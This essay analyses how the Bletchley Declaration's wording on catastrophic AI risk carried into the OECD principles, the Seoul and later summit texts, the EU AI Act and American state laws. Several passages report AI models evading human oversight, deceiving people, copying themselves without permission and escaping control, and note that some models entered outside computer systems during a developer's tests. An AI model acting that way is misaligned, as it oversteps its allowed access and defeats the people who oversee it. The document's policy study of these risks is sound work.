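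The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the summit risked overlooking many other harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as possible priorities. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, and Allan Nixon of the think tank Onward also thought its scope was too narrow.

The UK government had already said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses, and that the summit should not duplicate their work. Edwards responded that the British policy paper the government cited as part of that work made "no regulatory changes". After the summit, the government pointed out that countries had also noted risks such as bias and privacy.

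Strait was right that what counts as frontier AI changes over time. But his complaint about existing models applies better to the companies' definition than to the Declaration, whose phrase "match or exceed" covers the leading products of the day. The Declaration does affirm both kinds of risk, but this only partly answers the critics, who also worried about where governments would put their effort, because its specific agenda is for frontier AI.

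The charge of favouring large companies is harder to assess. Companies helped shape the concept, as Anderljung's co-authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But Anderljung worked at a research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and not every listed author endorsed every claim. The UK government itself warned in its discussion paper that the high cost of training could concentrate the market in a few firms.

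Safety requirements could add to that problem. If a full set of tests cost £2 million, a company that spent £100 million on training would pay 2% more, while one that spent £5 million would pay 40% more. But a company spending £5 million would rarely be at the frontier, and the Declaration imposed no tests or licences on anyone. The stronger responsibility it assigns falls mainly on the largest developers. The concern applies more to licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues raised as an option while warning that regulation could stifle innovation.

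### Was it strong enough for people worried about extreme risk?

In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about extreme risks, one commenter had a different complaint, that the text stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover or the death of everyone. The commenter still thought the wording slightly better than expected, gave it "maybe B+", and was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that had signed. They hoped for later agreements "with teeth". This one early reaction is little evidence of how common the view was.

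The Declaration can be compared with the more detailed proposals of Anderljung and colleagues, who argued in July that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They said governments would need three things: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance. The Bletchley governments made a start on safety standards by agreeing to work on evaluation metrics and testing tools. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans, which is much weaker than requiring them to report, and agreed nothing on enforcement.

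## Did later agreements and laws turn the new wording into duties?

On 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit opened, the OECD Council changed one definition in the OECD Recommendation. An AI system's objectives could now be "explicit or implicit" and no longer had to be "human-defined".

The OECD's digital policy committee approved the draft of the new definition of an AI system on 16 October, before the summit, so the summit did not cause this change. The OECD explained the update by noting that some systems are "capable of learning new objectives". It also wanted the European Union and Japan, which were working on their own rules, to use its definition, so its members updated that first and left the rest of the text for later.

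The new definition ruled out a weak argument that the principles do not cover a model whose goal nobody chose. But it imposed no duties, and the ten principles kept their 2019 wording for another six months.

### The OECD's revision of May 2024

The OECD committee approved a broader revision on 4 April 2024, according to the Council of the European Union (2024), and the OECD Council adopted it on 3 May. The changes most relevant to catastrophic risk were:

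| Subject | As first adopted in 2019 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | systems should be safe under "foreseeable use or misuse" | the same, plus safeguards against "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" |
| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Stopping a system | operators may retire it at any point | mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it, "as appropriate" |
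| Threshold | no "unreasonable safety risk" | no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |

The change to the threshold would help with cases like the four intrusions during Anthropic's tests. Under the 2019 wording, a company could argue that a model posed no safety risk if it broke into outside computers but injured no one. Since May 2024, an unreasonable security risk has been enough to meet the threshold.

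On misuse, governments seem to have been clarifying what they had always meant rather than admitting that the 2019 text had a gap, though this is not certain. The original Principle 1.4 did not limit misuse to careless or lawful users, so it arguably covered deliberate misuse already. In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD gave cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of intentional misuse and did not mention biological weapons. Governments also put the new words in Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, just after a new sentence on disinformation. A government worried about an engineered virus can quote the phrase, but the drafters' explanation gives little support for that reading.

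On loss of control, the revision looks more like an admission that the 2019 text had a gap. That text mentioned that operators could retire a system but did not recommend that anyone make sure they could. The OECD committee justified the new clause by citing the debate at Bletchley about humans losing control. When the OECD (2024) announced the revision, it listed this change first among the key elements. The committee still called the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall", which suggests it considered the gap small.

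The new clause is also weak. It does not identify who should provide the means to override a system, or require anyone to test whether those means work. "Undue harm" could cover both a chatbot's bad medical advice and a pandemic. The clause includes no instruction to keep a model off the market if its developer cannot build a reliable override, and "as appropriate" leaves room to argue that a particular system does not need one.

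The revised principles still do not mention catastrophe or frontier AI, apparently by design. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the update, says the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD covers in its work on the future. Yet the committee had added the override clause because of a risk that many governments would have called hypothetical in 2019.

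The revision did not change the G20 AI Principles, which still have the 2019 wording. Neither the override clause nor the reference to intentional misuse applies to China or any other G20 member that has not adhered to the OECD text.

### Severe risks at Seoul

The next summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the most detailed language on extreme risk that a large group of governments had agreed. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers wrote of "severe" risks and did not use the word "catastrophic". But they described two such risks much more precisely than the Bletchley governments had:

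- A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- A model might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

The first is mass-casualty misuse, and the second is loss of control. Ministers included a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its ability, so a government following the text would also have to examine how a model tends to behave. Their criteria for judging a model's risk also include "foreseeable uses and misuses," a phrase from the 2019 principles that the Bletchley Declaration had left out.

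The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which these risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Governments could have used such a threshold to define how much help an AI system could give with a biological weapon before the risk counted as severe.

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul ministerial statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign at Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China's representatives attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024). Its absence weakened the text, because much of the Bletchley Declaration's value came from having both the United States and China as signatories. Only ten countries and the European Union had signed the separate Seoul Declaration the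 day before, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

Sixteen companies made firmer promises than the governments did. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable". Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, a commitment the Bletchley Declaration lacked. The companies included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

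The promise was voluntary, though, and each company set its own thresholds. A company could choose a high threshold and release a risky model without breaking the promise.

### Why the thresholds did not arrive

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures discussed thresholds in November 2024, three months before the French summit. Researchers presented preliminary results from a survey of 166 experts and a public consultation with 45 participants. The OECD summary reports agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them, but no agreement on what should happen when a model crosses one. Participants also noted a lack of reliable methods for estimating risks.

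Some of the experts distinguished estimating how likely a model is to contribute to a mass-casualty attack, which is a question of fact even if the evidence is poor, from deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement. Better tests could improve the estimate, but a government would still have to decide whether to accept the risk in exchange for faster medical research.

### Paris and New Delhi

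The Seoul ministers' proposals did not appear in the text for the Paris summit of February 2025. Officials circulated a version three days beforehand as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has one short paragraph on trust and safety, which praises the previous summits, notes the "voluntary commitments launched there" and promises more work on transparency and on risks to reliable information. It does not mention severe risks, weapons or loss of control. The statement's main priorities include access to AI, jobs and energy use.

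Transformer's *Leaked* reported that experts who saw an earlier draft called it a "wasted opportunity". Business Standard reported that fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement contained no language about catastrophic harm, so neither country can have been objecting to such language.

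In the next declaration, issued in New Delhi in February 2026, governments called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). That phrase keeps "robust" and "secure" from "robust, secure and safe" but drops "safe". The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and described nearly every initiative they mentioned as voluntary or non-binding.

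This text attracted far more support. The published list has 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, along with the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), later reported a total of 91 countries and organisations. Dawn reported that critics considered the declaration too generic to protect the public.

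| Summit | Scale of harm | Loss of control | Mass-casualty misuse | United States, United Kingdom and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic" | "unintended issues of control" | "intentional misuse", with biotechnology as a concern | all signed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "severe" | evading human oversight | chemical and biological weapons | China did not sign |
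| Paris, 2025 | not described | not mentioned | not mentioned | United States and United Kingdom did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | not described | not mentioned | not mentioned | all signed |

The largest group of governments agreed to the summit text with the least about danger, partly because the hosts, France and India, wanted to discuss access and economic benefits instead. Those subjects matter more to most countries than the behaviour of models they do not build. But no later summit text took up the work on thresholds, so any duties have to be found in legislation.

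### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the European Union to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to ASIS International, the European Commission's examples include loss of control over a model and lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model providers began in August 2026.

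The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter stressed in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, and signing is not conclusive proof that they have complied.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The companies estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the process until it is.

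This last step fills a gap in the OECD's six steps of risk management, which do not cover what a developer should do when a risk stays too high. The code requires the developer to keep working to reduce it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that companies must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and document how they applied that level to each model. A company therefore cannot wait until it sees a worrying test result to decide what is acceptable. It can still choose a high level at the start, though the Commission's AI Office can examine that choice.

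Bletchley's influence is visible in the Act, although EU legislators did not name the declaration. In Recital 110, which helps explain the rules on general-purpose models, they wrote that "international approaches" had identified risks from intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the declaration's exact wording. They also warned there of a "chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, an idea from the G7's Hiroshima code. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities uses "match or exceed", as does Bletchley's definition of frontier AI. The Act's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD's revision of November 2023.

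Courts can use a recital to interpret the articles that create duties, though the recital creates none by itself. Some of the Bletchley wording has therefore entered binding law, where it helps explain what a company must look for.

### American state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first American law on frontier AI safety, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. Summaries of the risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters.

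California's legislators set numerical thresholds for "catastrophic" risk, which the Bletchley governments had not done. Their law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers both mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a crime or launching a cyberattack with no real human involvement, or escaping the control of the people who built or use it.

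California's thresholds are low compared with what researchers had proposed. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would exceed both of them, but it would fall well short of the "extreme" damage described by Shevlane and colleagues. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at 100 people and would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has a lower figure and no audit requirement.

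The reporting duty is narrower than the definition of risk suggests. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic's models injured no one when they entered outside systems in 2026, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so the company probably had no duty to report those incidents on this ground. The law also requires developers to explain their approach publicly, so that journalists, investors and regulators can hold them to it, but it does not forbid them to release a model they consider dangerous.

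Two more states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

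Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | assess and reduce systemic risks | in force |
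| California SB 53 | publish a framework, share risk assessments, report incidents | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | similar to California's, plus independent audits | takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

The Californian law defines an AI model using the OECD's wording from November 2023, lightly rearranged. An analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly quotes the definition as a machine-based system that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". This definition is the OECD's most successful contribution to binding law, and it covers models with goals their developers did not choose.

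### Have companies kept their promises?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies by March 2025. By then 20 companies had signed, so about 60% had kept their most visible promise. Two years earlier, no leading developer had such a policy.

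At least one of these policies sets its limit with an undefined phrase such as "severe harm", so nobody outside the company can tell when it has crossed that limit.

Some evidence suggests that such policies affect what companies do. Anthropic was following its own policy when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, but the company itself ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose the remedy.

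The OECD has tried to make companies' claims easier to compare. In February 2025 it launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary text issued the same week as the Bletchley summit. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

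When companies all answer the same questionnaire, omissions are easier to notice. If 19 companies describe their tests for biological risks and one does not, a journalist can ask why. But the companies describe their own practices, and a company can report that it tests for dangerous abilities without disclosing how many it found or whether it ever delayed a model because of them. The reports are therefore much better evidence of what companies consider good practice than of whether they follow it.

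The Illinois law matters because independent audits would help with this. Until the audits begin in 2028, public evidence on compliance will come mainly from companies, whistleblowers and evaluators the companies have given access.

### Did the wording cause any of this?

The Bletchley summit led at least in part to the OECD's override clause, because the committee cited the summit as its reason for the clause. The Seoul texts also built openly on Bletchley. Its influence on the laws is harder to establish, because legislators had other reasons to act.

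The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular and months before the summit, the European Parliament added rules for foundation models, the broad class that includes the largest language models. The European Union would almost certainly have regulated these models without the Bletchley Declaration. The shared phrases in Recital 110 suggest that the declaration had a smaller influence, on how legislators described the dangers.

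California's SB 53 has mostly local origins. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, SB 53 was an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. In the act itself, *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature credited the report and testimony at its own hearings, and pointed to advances in AI capabilities.

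The timing also counts against the summits as the main cause of the laws. Governments dropped extreme risk from the summit texts in 2025 and 2026, just as the European Union and three American states were beginning to regulate it. If the summit wording had been driving the laws, the two should have become stronger or weaker together. Models improved throughout that period, which fits the legislators' own explanation better.

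Laws take time, however, and those of 2025 may reflect the language of 2023 and 2024, most plausibly through promises companies had made. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds. A year later, the European code asked for a framework similar to the ones companies already had, and California made publishing one compulsory. A law is easier to pass when most of the companies it covers have already promised to do what it requires, and it is harder for them to argue that compliance is impossible.

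Even this route began before the declaration. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and the British government asked companies for theirs before the summit opened. The summits probably led other companies, including some outside the United States and Europe, to adopt the practice sooner.

Legislators in Sacramento and Brussels acted on forecasts, test results and the models' evident progress, without waiting for a disaster. The intrusions that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 came after Newsom had signed SB 53 and the European duties had begun to apply. Bletchley had popularized the category of frontier AI, but California's legislators also warned that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law.
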